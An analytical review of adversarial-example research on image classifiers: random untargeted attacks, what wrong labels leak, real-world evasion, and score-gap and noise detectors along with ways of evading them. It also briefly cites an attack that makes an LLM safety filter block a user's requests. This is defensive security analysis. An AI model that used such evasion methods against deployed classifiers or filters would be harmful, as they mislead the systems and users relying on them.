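The largest CIFAR-10 figure can't be an $L_2$ distance on the scale the paper describes. Kwon and colleagues write that they kept every pixel value between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest possible distance, between an all-black image and an all-white one, is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4.

Their descriptions of the distance measure don't make clear which one they used. They write that the method uses $L_2$, but call the distortion term in the loss an $L_0$ distance, which would count the changed pixels. They also define $L_2$ as a sum of square roots instead of the square root of a sum. Taken literally, that definition adds up the absolute changes, which gives the $L_1$ distance, and an $L_1$ distance of 177.4 is possible.

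The CIFAR-10 figures more likely use the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files. In the 2020 paper, Kwon, Park and Kim define $L_2$ correctly and still report an average of 189.2 for one CIFAR-10 attack. Their figure for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, 27.37, is almost the same as the 27.41 in the 2018 paper, so the two papers seem to measure distortion the same way.

Another group's results also suggest that Kwon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figure, 27.41, is an $L_2$ distance on the 0–255 pixel scale. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) reports average $L_2$ distances of 1.398 on MNIST and 0.157 on CIFAR-10 for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. Kwon and colleagues' MNIST figure for that attack is almost the same, at 1.40. Dividing 27.41 by 255 gives 0.107, which is reasonably close to 0.157 for a different network. If 27.41 were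 an $L_1$ distance on the 0–1 scale, the $L_2$ distance would have to be at least 0.49, about three times 0.157.

On this reading, the random untargeted attack needed an average $L_2$ perturbation of about 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and at most 0.70. That makes the CIFAR-10 perturbations about twelve times smaller than the MNIST ones on a common scale. Kwon and colleagues conclude the opposite, that CIFAR-10 images end up more distorted than MNIST digits because they contain more pixels. The number of pixels couldn't have explained the reported gap anyway, because going from 784 values to 3,072 only doubles the $L_2$ distance if each value changes by the same amount.

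The correction also helps explain the test with people. The typical change to a CIFAR-10 value is about 0.8 grey levels out of 255, which nobody would notice. On MNIST it is about 18 grey levels.

Changes this small can be lost when the attacker saves the image, because image files usually store whole grey levels. Rounding would erase the smallest CIFAR-10 perturbation, 0.004, and alter many of the others. An attacker who has to save the image as a file therefore needs to check the label again after rounding.

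### The price of a random class

Comparing the random attack with the ordinary one on the same dataset avoids the problem of scale. In Kwon and colleagues' results, the random attack raises the average perturbation from 1.40 to 1.99 on MNIST (42 per cent) and from 27.41 to 42.32 on CIFAR-10 (54 per cent). They also report that their attack causes less distortion than the $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ versions of Carlini–Wagner, but those versions minimise a different quantity, so the comparison is little help in measuring how much distortion randomness adds.

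The extra distance depends on which class the attacker draws. Morimoto and colleagues aimed attacks at the classes the network ranked second through fifth for the original image. The table gives the average $L_2$ perturbation for the Carlini–Wagner attack, with each average taken over 1,000 successful attacks.

| Class the attacker aims for | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 1.398 | 0.157 | 0.154 |
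| Ranked second | 1.417 | 0.161 | 0.160 |
| Ranked third | 1.649 | 0.211 | 0.186 |
| Ranked fourth | 1.813 | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| Ranked fifth | 1.990 | 0.268 | 0.201 |

On CIFAR-10, pushing an image into the fifth-ranked class takes 66 per cent more effort than pushing it into the second-ranked class. Accepting any wrong class takes slightly less effort than targeting the second-ranked one, as one would expect if the nearest boundary sometimes belongs to another class.

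A random draw from nine wrong classes lands on one of these four ranks four times in nine. The experiment didn't cover the sixth to tenth ranks, but they presumably require at least as large a perturbation as the fifth. If so, a random class on CIFAR-10 needs an average perturbation of at least 0.247, which is 57 per cent more than an ordinary attack. The same calculation for MNIST gives an increase of at least 34 per cent. Both results are in line with what Kwon and colleagues measured. The table is much less informative for ImageNet, because a random draw from 999 wrong classes will almost always fall far below fifth place.

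A one-step attack needs a far larger perturbation to reach a random class than to reach the second-ranked one. When Morimoto and colleagues used FGSM on CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was 1.06 for the second-ranked class, 6.08 for the third and 9.18 for the fifth. FGSM moves in a straight line and can't correct its course, so it often has to go a long way to reach the right class. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that sees only the winning label, needed 0.43 for the second-ranked class and 0.66 for the fifth. At least on small images, then, the relative increase is similar for an attacker without the model's gradients and one who uses them over many steps.

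The attacker also needs computing time. Kwon, Park and Kim compared untargeted and targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks. The untargeted attack needed 400 iterations on MNIST and 6,000 on CIFAR-10, while the targeted attack needed 500 and 10,000. The targeted perturbations were also 56 per cent larger on MNIST and 71 per cent larger on CIFAR-10. To save time, they proposed dropping the distortion term from the loss. This cut the targeted CIFAR-10 attack to 2,000 iterations but made the average perturbation four times as large.

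Forcing the classifier to choose a particular wrong class may take less extra distortion in larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, support their theorem about the shrinking gap between targeted and untargeted attacks with experiments. They scaled the same pictures down to four sizes, from 400 pixels on a side to 64, and trained separate networks for each size. Using the same pictures isolates the effect of size, whereas CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ in subject matter and number of classes. The extra distortion needed for a chosen class was modest, and it decreased as the images grew.

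These experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that real images are concentrated in much smaller regions than such proofs usually assume. But their datasets had only 10 to 30 classes. With a thousand classes, a randomly chosen class will usually look nothing like the original, which could keep the attack difficult even for large images.

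Besides distortion and time, the attack requires good access to the model. Kwon and colleagues argue that an attacker without white-box access can craft the attack on a substitute model, but Ozbulak and colleagues' results suggest that the target model then tends to misclassify the images into the usual neighbouring classes again.

### What happens when the budget is fixed

So far the attacker could make the perturbation as large as necessary. Under a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, some wrong classes may be out of reach. Suppose an image of a dog can be turned into a cat, a horse or a deer within the budget, but not into the six other wrong classes of CIFAR-10. An ordinary untargeted attack can succeed on this image every time, while a random untargeted attack that draws its target class only once succeeds one time in three.

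The attacker can draw another class after each failure. If the attacker never repeats a class, it takes 2.5 draws on average to hit one of the three reachable classes out of nine. Every attack now succeeds, but part of the class pattern has returned, because the result is always a cat, a horse or a deer.

Let $S(x)$ be the set of wrong classes within reach of image $x$. With redrawing, the confusion table becomes

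$$P(r \mid y) = \text{average over images } x \text{ of class } y \text{ of } \begin{cases} 1/|S(x)| & \text{if } r \in S(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

How much this reveals depends on whether the attack can reach the same classes from different images of one class. It often can, because images of one class tend to have the same neighbouring classes.

The next table shows the extreme case with ten equally common classes. All images of a class have the same $m$ wrong classes within reach, and each class is within reach of $m$ others. The last column gives the mutual information between the wrong label and the original class, $\log_2(10/m)$ bits.

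| Classes within reach, $m$ | One draw succeeds | Average draws until success | Defender's best guess is right | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 5 | 100% | 3.32 bits |
| 3 | 33% | 2.5 | 33% | 1.74 bits |
| 6 | 67% | 1.4 | 17% | 0.74 bits |
| 9 | 100% | 1 | 11% | 0.15 bits |

Real images of the same class differ, so the true leak would be smaller than the first three rows show. A successful attack still leaks more when the budget is tighter.

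The problem remains even if the attacker draws a target class only once. If the attacker discards the failures, the remaining adversarial examples still contain only classes that the attack could reach. If the attacker submits the failures too, the classifier will often label them correctly.

Falling back on an ordinary attack after a failed draw is worse than redrawing. In the dog example, the first draw fails two times out of three, and the ordinary attack then sends each of those images to the nearest class, say cat. Together with the one in nine that drew cat at the start, 78 per cent of the dogs end up classified as cats, compared with 33 per cent with redrawing.

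The attacker has to choose between success and concealment mainly when the distortion budget is quite small, or when the defender has made the classes harder to reach. If the CIFAR-10 distortions in Kwon and colleagues' paper, measured on an undefended network, are on the 0–255 scale, they have a mean of 0.166 and a standard deviation of 0.096 on the 0–1 scale. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 is then about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, so at least 92 per cent of the perturbations must fit within it, whatever the shape of the distribution (by Cantelli's inequality).

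### Avoiding some classes instead of drawing one

Some attackers don't need an even spread and only want to rule out certain mistakes. If the aim is to disguise a tank, it is little use for the classifier to call it an armoured vehicle. Kwon, Park and Kim mention a variant for this purpose, the selective untargeted attack, in which the attacker lists the classes to avoid and accepts any other. With $A$ as the list, which always includes the correct class, the problem is

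$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) \notin A$$

If $A$ contains only the correct class, this is an ordinary untargeted attack. If $A$ contains every class except $r$, it is the random untargeted attack once $r$ has been drawn. Adding a class to $A$ can never reduce the size of the smallest perturbation needed, so that size generally lies between the sizes for these two attacks.

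Avoiding certain classes doesn't remove the pattern. The attack still moves each image to the nearest class the attacker hasn't excluded, and a defender could build a new confusion table for it. If the attacker excludes nines when attacking sevens, the classifier will mistake the sevens for the next-nearest digits.

Kwon and colleagues recommend their method only to attackers who need to hide the pattern, and an ordinary attack to everyone else. They plan to extend the work to audio and video, and to devote a future study to "developing a defense system for the proposed method", but they don't outline how such a defence might work.

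## When does a system need the original class back, and do real attackers work this way?

Many systems don't need to recover the original class of an adversarial example. A phone that detects a suspicious face image can ask for a passcode. Recovering the class matters when refusing to classify the input is dangerous. The random untargeted attack is a practical concern only if someone has a reason to use it.

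### When refusing is not enough

Morimoto and colleagues give the example of an altered stop sign. If a car rejects the sign as suspicious, it fails to stop, just as the attacker wanted. Stopping at every suspicious sign is also dangerous, because the original may have been a speed limit sign. The car therefore has to estimate what the sign originally was. They accept that rejecting suspicious images is enough for many other tasks.

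Which response is better depends on the costs. *When Not to Classify* (2017) explains that a classifier with the option to refuse can minimise its expected losses if its designers know what refusals and errors cost. In access control, for example, letting in an intruder costs far more than turning away a legitimate user. Suppose an error costs $c_e$, a refusal costs $c_r$, and the defender's best guess is right with probability $p$. Guessing is then better than refusing when

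$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_r$$

In Zheng and colleagues' MNIST results, the best guess of the original class from the wrong label is right about 37 per cent of the time. A defender who knows the input is adversarial should therefore guess only if a refusal is more than 63 per cent as bad as an error. If the attacker draws the wrong class at random, the best guess is right 11 per cent of the time and the threshold rises to 89 per cent.

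Partial information about the original class can be enough for a car to choose the right action. Suppose running a stop sign is ten times as bad as stopping needlessly. The car should then stop whenever the probability of a stop sign exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If 5 per cent of signs are stop signs and the label gives no information about the original class, the car should drive on. If the class pattern raises the probability to 40 per cent, it should stop, even if some other sign is still more likely.

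The system can also pass the image to a person. That should work well against the random untargeted attack, because people in Kwon and colleagues' test recognised the altered images almost as often as the originals. But a moving car can't wait for a person to answer. Research on attacks against systems that hand inputs to experts is also recent, and *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) claims to be the first study of the subject.

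### Overloading a system that refuses

Refusal gives an attacker something else to exploit. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a way to make an attack detector flag text that the classifier still labels correctly. On a social network, moderators would check the flagged posts, find the labels correct, and lose time and eventually trust in the detector. Recovery could make this worse, because relabelling the flagged posts would introduce errors.

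The refusals may harm an ordinary user. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) considers an attacker who inserts a short string into the template for a user's requests to a language model, so that a safety filter blocks those requests. One such string is 22 characters long and mostly nonsense. In intrusion detection, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) warns that a false alarm could lead the system to delete harmless or important information.

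If people review the suspicious inputs, an attacker can also use up their time. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that a commercial phishing detector referred 9,174 uncertain web pages to analysts in July 2022, counting only the 40 most commonly imitated domains. That is about 300 a day, so an attacker who could trigger another 300 a day would double that workload.

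### What the military scenario assumes

The 2018 papers use a wartime scenario. Kwon and colleagues argue that security matters more than performance when facing an enemy, so hiding the class pattern is worth the extra distortion.

Their example of the altered U-turn sign is slightly odd. Some wrong signs would hardly affect where an enemy vehicle goes, so an attacker who wanted to misdirect it would do better to choose a specific one. Concealing the sign's original class helps only if the enemy tries to work it out without looking at the sign.

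The scenario also assumes white-box access to the enemy's model. Kwon and colleagues call this assumption "feasible and conservative", because an attacker without such access can train a substitute. According to *When Not to Classify*, copying an online service's decisions may take ten thousand queries or more. An army would have to capture an enemy vehicle to query its model, and the enemy might update the model in the meantime.

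In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much knowing about the target network helps an attacker. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network that classified 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly, then attacked it with FGSM. Accuracy fell to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about the network, and to 18 per cent when the attacker knew neither its architecture nor its training data.

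An attacker with little knowledge could therefore still do most of the damage, at least to this simple model. But the experiment measured only lost accuracy. An army working from a substitute model could probably still cause errors, but it would lose much of the concealment, because the real model often doesn't output the class the army chose.

Kwon and colleagues' attack also changes pixels directly. An enemy who could do that to a military camera feed would already be inside the network, with more destructive options available. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has to alter the object itself, for instance with paint or stickers. They conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and there are often cheaper and more effective alternatives. An article from AFCEA, an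 association for military communications and electronics, argues, however, that military opponents have the time, energy and ability to build such attacks. Opponents with that ability may still prefer a simpler method, such as a camouflage net.

### How people evade deployed systems

The phishing study is the most direct evidence on what real attackers do. It looked at a detector that combined several image classifiers, which checked things like logos and login forms. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the pages the detector was uncertain about for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had found 100, after going through 4,600 pages. Most of the others were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

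The 100 pages used simple tricks, and some used more than one. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that the phishers used gradient calculations to make any of the pages, but say this is extremely difficult to prove.

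The sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confidently accept a page, the page would never have reached the analysts. The study therefore can't rule out sophisticated methods, although it does show that crude ones are common.

Incident collections provide little evidence of how real attackers work. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, but Apruzzese and colleagues got only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The low counts may partly reflect the search terms, since a news report about a fooled classifier might use neither. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed the supposedly real-world cases in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and found that some were non-malicious tests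 by academics or attacks that would not have achieved a real attacker's goals.

Skilled attackers do consider more technical methods. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. The detectors returned a phishing probability for each page submitted, and the number of queries affected the ranking. The winning team had planned to train a substitute model to copy the detectors' behaviour, but dropped the idea after seeing that the leader had made only a few hundred queries. The team won with 320 queries by expertly rewriting the pages' code. This took two people 42 days, while another contestant, working alone, finished in 12 days with 608 queries.

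Real platforms also make classifiers harder to query. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first is meant to block automated activity, including rapid repeated queries, and content classifiers come last. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer stopped them, so the attempt provides little information for training a substitute model.

An attack can do harm without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might try random changes to a file and keep those that work best, which is still a search for adversarial examples. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a claim from work by Apruzzese that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, so it is not independent evidence for that claim.

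Nobody has a reliable figure for how often attackers use gradients. The known cases suggest that they rarely do, and cost is a plausible reason. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, not the optimisation. If building such tools becomes cheap, evidence from 2022 will be a poor guide to how attackers work.

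Altered road signs have been much less effective on real cars than in the laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested stickers designed to make cars miss stop signs and speed limit signs. It tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, using four car models from major brands. Only two combinations worked, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. Both were against stop signs on the same car, and each succeeded in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when they transferred the attacks between research models.

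One reason may be that three of the four cars stored a detected sign until they had passed it, even if it disappeared for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. Making a false sign appear is easier, because one success is enough. So an attacker who wants a stop sign to register only as a different sign has to both hide the stop sign and make the false one appear.

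### Do attackers care which wrong answer they get?

Real attackers usually want a particular result. A phisher wants the detector to classify a page as harmless, and the stickers in Wang and colleagues' tests were meant to keep the car from detecting any sign. Identity fraud requires a match with a particular person or document. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks of the ID.me service in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes and other people's pictures to try to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently.

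Face recognition also gives attackers a better reason to use the random untargeted attack than the U-turn sign does. The NIST report mentions printed glasses frames that let the wearer either evade recognition or impersonate someone else. A wanted person walking past a camera may not care who the system mistakes them for, while investigators want to know who it was. If the system stores only names, nobody can check the picture later, so a randomly chosen name would hide the person better than the nearest lookalike's would. This use is plausible, but none of these studies documents anyone choosing a wrong class at random to fool a deployed system.

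### NIST's assessment of the defences

In the NIST report, which is guidance rather than regulation, Vassilev and colleagues are cautious about existing defences. Many of those proposed in recent years failed against stronger attacks. Researchers bypassed ten detection methods in one study and thirteen defences in another. The report also cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a classifier that resists them. This is a problem for both rejection and recovery, which usually depend on detection.

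They identify three kinds of defence that have held up, none of which relies on the class pattern:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It is expensive and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It can guarantee that small perturbations won't change the answer, but typically only for some inputs.
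- Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a network resists certain perturbations. It is slow and hard to apply to large networks.

The report concludes that building models that resist evasion while remaining accurate "remains an open problem".

### Two classes, or no fixed list

Phishing, malware and spam filters often have only two classes, harmful and harmless. With only one wrong class, ordinary untargeted, targeted and random untargeted attacks all have the same goal. If there are $K$ equally common classes and the attacker picks the wrong one uniformly at random, the wrong label gives $\log_2 \frac{K}{K-1}$ bits of information about the original class. For two classes that is one bit, which is enough to identify the original. A defender who knows that an input is adversarial can therefore recover its class by switching the label.

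In a filter, recovering the original class often has the same effect as rejecting the input. If the defender suspects that someone has disguised a phishing page as harmless, relabelling it as phishing and refusing to show it both block the page, so the only difficulty is detecting the disguise.

Attackers can still exploit both false negatives and false positives. *AdVersarial* (2018) studies ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. A website can disguise an advertisement as ordinary content, or plant a harmless element that the blocker mistakes for an advertisement. If the element disappears, the website can detect the blocker.

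Other systems have no fixed list of classes. The NIST report describes Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognition, which slightly alters a recording so that the system transcribes it as any text the attacker chooses. The attacker has no obvious way to draw a wrong answer from all possible sentences with equal probability. Most would be gibberish, which would make the attack conspicuous, so the attacker has to decide which sentences are plausible and how often to use each. Those choices could create a new pattern.

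A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in ordinary text, creates the same difficulty for attackers and defenders. If most wrong answers appear only once, the defender can't fill in a confusion table without first grouping answers by meaning, for example by counting "a small dog" and "a puppy" as one class. If the user supplies a list of possible labels, the table depends on that list. Adding "wolf" could change the model's answer from "cat" to "wolf" for many attacked images of dogs.

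The underlying tendency may survive, because an attack that can succeed with any wrong answer can still succeed with the easiest one to reach. But it is unclear how strong the pattern would be or how much a defender could learn from it. Vassilev and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether combining images and text makes models more resistant to attack, and list testing such models as an open challenge.

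## Do the classifier's scores still give a random untargeted example away?

An attacker who picks the wrong class at random makes the label useless as a clue, but the classifier's scores can still show that someone altered the image. A smallest-perturbation attack stops as soon as the chosen class has the highest score, because any further change would only add distortion. The top two scores are then almost equal, whichever class the attacker picked.

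For the 7 that an attacker wants the network to read as a 2, the logits started at 12 for class 7, 8 for class 9 and 3 for class 2. The finished adversarial example might have 7.21 for class 2, 7.20 for class 7 and 6.9 for class 9. Ordinary digits rarely produce a lead as small as class 2's 0.01. The runner-up here is the original class, but another image might end with class 9 just behind class 2. The near-tie is therefore better evidence that the image was attacked than of which digit it originally showed.

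### Detecting a near-tie

In 2021 Kwon and three colleagues published a detector that uses this clue. It leaves the classifier unchanged and has four steps:

1. Run the image through the classifier and read the scores from its last layer.
2. Find the highest and second-highest scores.
3. Subtract the second from the first to get the score gap.
4. Flag the image as adversarial if the gap is below a threshold $T$, and accept it otherwise.

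Their example is a handwritten 8, which the classifier originally gave a score of 14.1 for class 8. After the attack, class 7 scored 8.417 and class 8 scored 8.411, so the classifier labeled the digit a 7 by a margin of only 0.006.

They tested the detector against the Carlini–Wagner attack on a small MNIST network and a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they made 1,000 untargeted and 1,000 targeted adversarial examples.

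| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score gap, original images | 10.641 | 1.623 |
| Mean score gap, untargeted examples | 0.0119 | 0.131 |
| Mean score gap, targeted examples | 0.0068 | 0.082 |
| Untargeted examples detected | 99.05% | 94.7% |
| Targeted examples detected | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The MNIST gaps may contain an error. Kwon's group describe the average gap for originals as more than 90 times the untargeted one and nearly 200 times the targeted one, but the figures in their table give ratios of about 890 and 1,560. Either way, the gap is much larger for originals than for adversarial examples.

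They attribute the smaller gap for targeted examples to their larger distortion. That explanation is doubtful, because the gap depends on where the attack stops relative to the boundary, not on how much it changed the image. But the result does suggest that forcing a particular class does not remove the near-tie.

This detector may be the closest thing to the defence that Kwon and colleagues left to future work in 2018. The 2021 experiments used "randomly targeted" examples, and a random untargeted attack also picks the wrong class at random. In the sample images, however, the target is always one above the original class. If all the targeted examples followed that rule, the wrong classes weren't random. This should hardly affect the detection rates, because the detector ignores which class scored highest.

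Raising the threshold catches more adversarial examples but also flags more ordinary images. Kwon's group suggest a value as low as 0.05 for a defender who needs few false alarms. They chose the thresholds for their reported detection rates by looking at errors on the same examples used to measure those rates, so the rates are slightly too high.

When attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose the CIFAR-10 detector flags 5 per cent of ordinary images, and one image in a hundred is adversarial. Out of 1,000 images, it would flag about nine of the ten adversarial ones and about 50 ordinary ones, so 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The false alarms would fall on images that are hard to classify, since those also produce near-ties. CIFAR-10 has more of these images than MNIST, and Kwon's group attribute the weaker results there to the classifier's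 lower accuracy.

### How an attacker passes the threshold

The detection rates apply to an attacker who knows the classifier but not the threshold. An attacker who knows both can raise the confidence margin $\kappa$, the lead at which the Carlini–Wagner attack stops pushing the wrong class further ahead. Suppose the threshold is 0.25, a value from one of the MNIST experiments, and the attacker sets $\kappa$ to 0.3. The image of an 8 in the example might then end up with scores of 8.56 for class 7 and 8.26 for class 8. The gap of 0.30 is above the threshold, so the detector accepts the image.

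This makes the perturbation only a little larger. For an average MNIST digit, an ordinary untargeted attack has to close a score gap of about 10.641, and now it also has to put the new class ahead by a margin of 0.3. If the scores change at a steady rate, the perturbation grows by $0.3/10.641$, or about 3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the same margin adds $0.3/1.623$, or about 18 per cent. The relative increase should be smaller for a randomly drawn class, because that class usually starts further behind.

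Keeping the threshold secret doesn't help much either. A usable threshold has to be well below the gap of most ordinary images, so the attacker can exceed it without knowing its exact value. On MNIST, a margin of 2 is eight times the threshold in the example and makes the perturbation roughly 19 per cent larger.

Kwon also worked on the attacker's side. *Optimized Adversarial Example With Classification Score Pattern Vulnerability Removed* (Kwon, Ko and Kim, 2022) presents an attack intended to remove the score pattern.

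The 2021 detector's designers accept that an attacker who knows the threshold can get past the detector, but they argue that the extra distortion would then expose the attack to a person or another kind of detector. On CIFAR-10, a person is unlikely to notice the distortion. For the wrong class to lead by as much as the right class does in an average original image, the attacker needs a margin of about 1.6, which roughly doubles the perturbation. Even then, the typical pixel value changes by only about one grey level, if the 2018 distortion figures are on the 0–255 scale.

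Other detectors have a better chance. *MagNet* (2017) uses autoencoders, networks that learn to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. They rebuild unusual images badly, so a large reconstruction error is a sign of an attack. It also has a reformer, which moves slightly altered images back towards ordinary ones. Against Carlini–Wagner examples with margins from 0 to 40, accuracy on MNIST stayed above 99 per cent. Examples with a high margin tended to have a large reconstruction error, as expected from the argument about extra distortion.

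But MagNet failed against attackers who planned for it, as Carlini and Wagner showed in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). They used their own autoencoders in place of the defender's and set the margin $\kappa$ to 1 to make the examples more likely to transfer. That margin is four times the score-gap threshold in the MNIST example. They drew each target uniformly from the incorrect classes, so this was in effect a random untargeted attack.

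MagNet also fails against an attack that measures distortion differently. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested an attack related to Carlini–Wagner that also penalises the total absolute change to the pixels. At a margin of 15, MagNet classified 90 per cent of Carlini–Wagner examples correctly but only 9.7 per cent of those from the related attack. A strengthened MagNet for MNIST still let through about 40 per cent of the related attack's examples.

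### Using all the scores

A single threshold also fails against attacks that leave the wrong class far ahead, because their examples have a gap at least as large as an ordinary image's. In *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021) replaced the threshold with a support-vector machine, a standard method that can separate two groups of data with a curved border. They trained it on all ten class scores of original images and their attacked versions.

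They compared the two detectors on three CIFAR-10 networks, choosing the threshold automatically from training data. The table shows the share of correct decisions for VGG19. Half the images were originals, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The basic iterative method is a many-step version of FGSM and is closely related to PGD. The boundary attack uses only the classifier's predicted label.

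| Attack on VGG19 | Score-gap threshold | Support-vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 85.2% | 98.7% |
| FGSM | 71.6% | 82.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner and basic iterative, mixed | 67.4% | 89.9% |
| Boundary and basic iterative, mixed | 73.5% | 95.9% |

For the two attacks that end near the boundary, the score gap alone does about as well as all ten scores. The FGSM results look poor partly because the detectors also had to flag images on which the attack had failed. The network still labelled about 40 per cent of the attacked images correctly.

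A single threshold can flag only one extreme of the gap, which limits it when two attacks are mixed. If it catches every Carlini–Wagner example, misses every example from the other attack and raises no false alarms, it makes the right decision for 75 per cent of the images. The measured results are all close to or below that figure when the basic iterative method is one of the two attacks. A support-vector machine can flag both extremes and accept the gaps in between.

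Very high confidence can be a clue. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* found that PGD usually raised the average of the logits on ImageNet. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) point out that an attacker can keep optimising after the wrong class has reached 100 per cent confidence, and argue that this makes the example harder to detect. A defender should look for this excess in the logits rather than the probabilities, because a logit lead of 40 and a lead of 80 both round to 100 per cent.

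This helps against attackers who stop too early or go too far. An attacker who knows the detector can aim for scores in between, and Uelwer and colleagues did not test against such an attacker.

### Hiding the scores from the attacker

A defender can also try to stop the attacker from using the scores. In *AdvGuard*, Kwon and Lee (2024) built a network that returns random confidence values. An attacker optimising an image needs the scores to tell whether a small change brings the wrong class closer, and random values don't show this. The network correctly classified 100 per cent of optimised adversarial examples on MNIST and 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10.

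These numbers are hard to interpret as evidence of robustness. In Kwon's earlier experiments, VGG19 had about 91 per cent accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. A figure of 99.5 per cent on attacked images therefore suggests that the test used images the network already classified correctly, and that the attack hardly moved them towards another class because it had no useful scores to follow.

An attacker with white-box access can ignore the random values and use the true scores instead. An adversarial example made this way will fool the network if it still returns the label with the highest true score. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a similar case, in which a final step rounds the logits and leaves no usable gradient, but the attacker can remove that step. The paper also broke a defence that made the scores jump erratically after tiny changes to the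 image. Averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations gave the attack a reliable direction, and accuracy fell to zero.

An attacker without the model can use a method that needs only the winning label, such as the boundary attack. Keeping the true scores private makes it harder for this attacker to set the confidence margin precisely, so the defender could still check those scores for near-ties. The attacker can respond by pushing the image further past the boundary.

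### Adding noise and watching the scores

Adding random noise to an image gives the defender information that the image's own scores don't contain. Kwon's group used a simple form of this test as a first stage before the score-gap detector. They added noise to an MNIST image and flagged it if the label changed. In one example, a 7 altered to be classified as a 4 was classified as a 7 again after they added noise. This stage caught about 65 per cent of the adversarial examples, and the two stages together caught 99.5 per cent of untargeted and 99.9 per cent of targeted ones. However, an image far past the decision boundary can keep its label under noise.

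In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) look for a smaller effect. Adding noise to an adversarial example often raises the original class's score relative to the wrong one, even when the label stays the same. They attribute this to the attack fitting its perturbation so closely to one image that noise partly undoes it.

Let $r$ be the label the classifier gives and $z$ any other class. For noise $\eta$, the change in their relative score is

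$$g_{r,z}(x,\eta) = \big(Z(x+\eta)_z - Z(x+\eta)_r\big) - \big(Z(x)_z - Z(x)_r\big)$$

A positive value means that $z$ has gained on $r$. Some gain is normal, because noise makes a classifier less certain, and some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. The defender therefore measures the mean $\mu_{r,z}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{r,z}$ of this change on ordinary images. For a new image, the defender averages over many draws of noise:

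$$\bar g_{r,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\frac{g_{r,z}(x,\eta) - \mu_{r,z}}{\sigma_{r,z}}\right]$$

If this exceeds a threshold $\tau_{r,z}$ for any class $z$, the defender flags the image. The defender then takes the class whose value exceeds its threshold by the most as the estimate of the original class.

Suppose a network labels a dog as a ship, with logits of 15 for ship, 6 for dog and 5 for cat. Ship's lead of 9 is large enough for a score-gap detector to accept the image. When the defender adds noise to copies of the image, the average logits are 11 for ship, 8 for dog and 5.2 for cat. Dog now trails ship by 3 instead of 9, a gain of 6, and cat has gained 4.2. If dog normally gains 1 on ship with a standard deviation of 1, its standardised gain is 5. If cat normally gains 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, its standardised gain is 2.25. Only dog exceeds a threshold of 3, so the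 defender flags the image and guesses dog, although the network still labels every noisy copy a ship.

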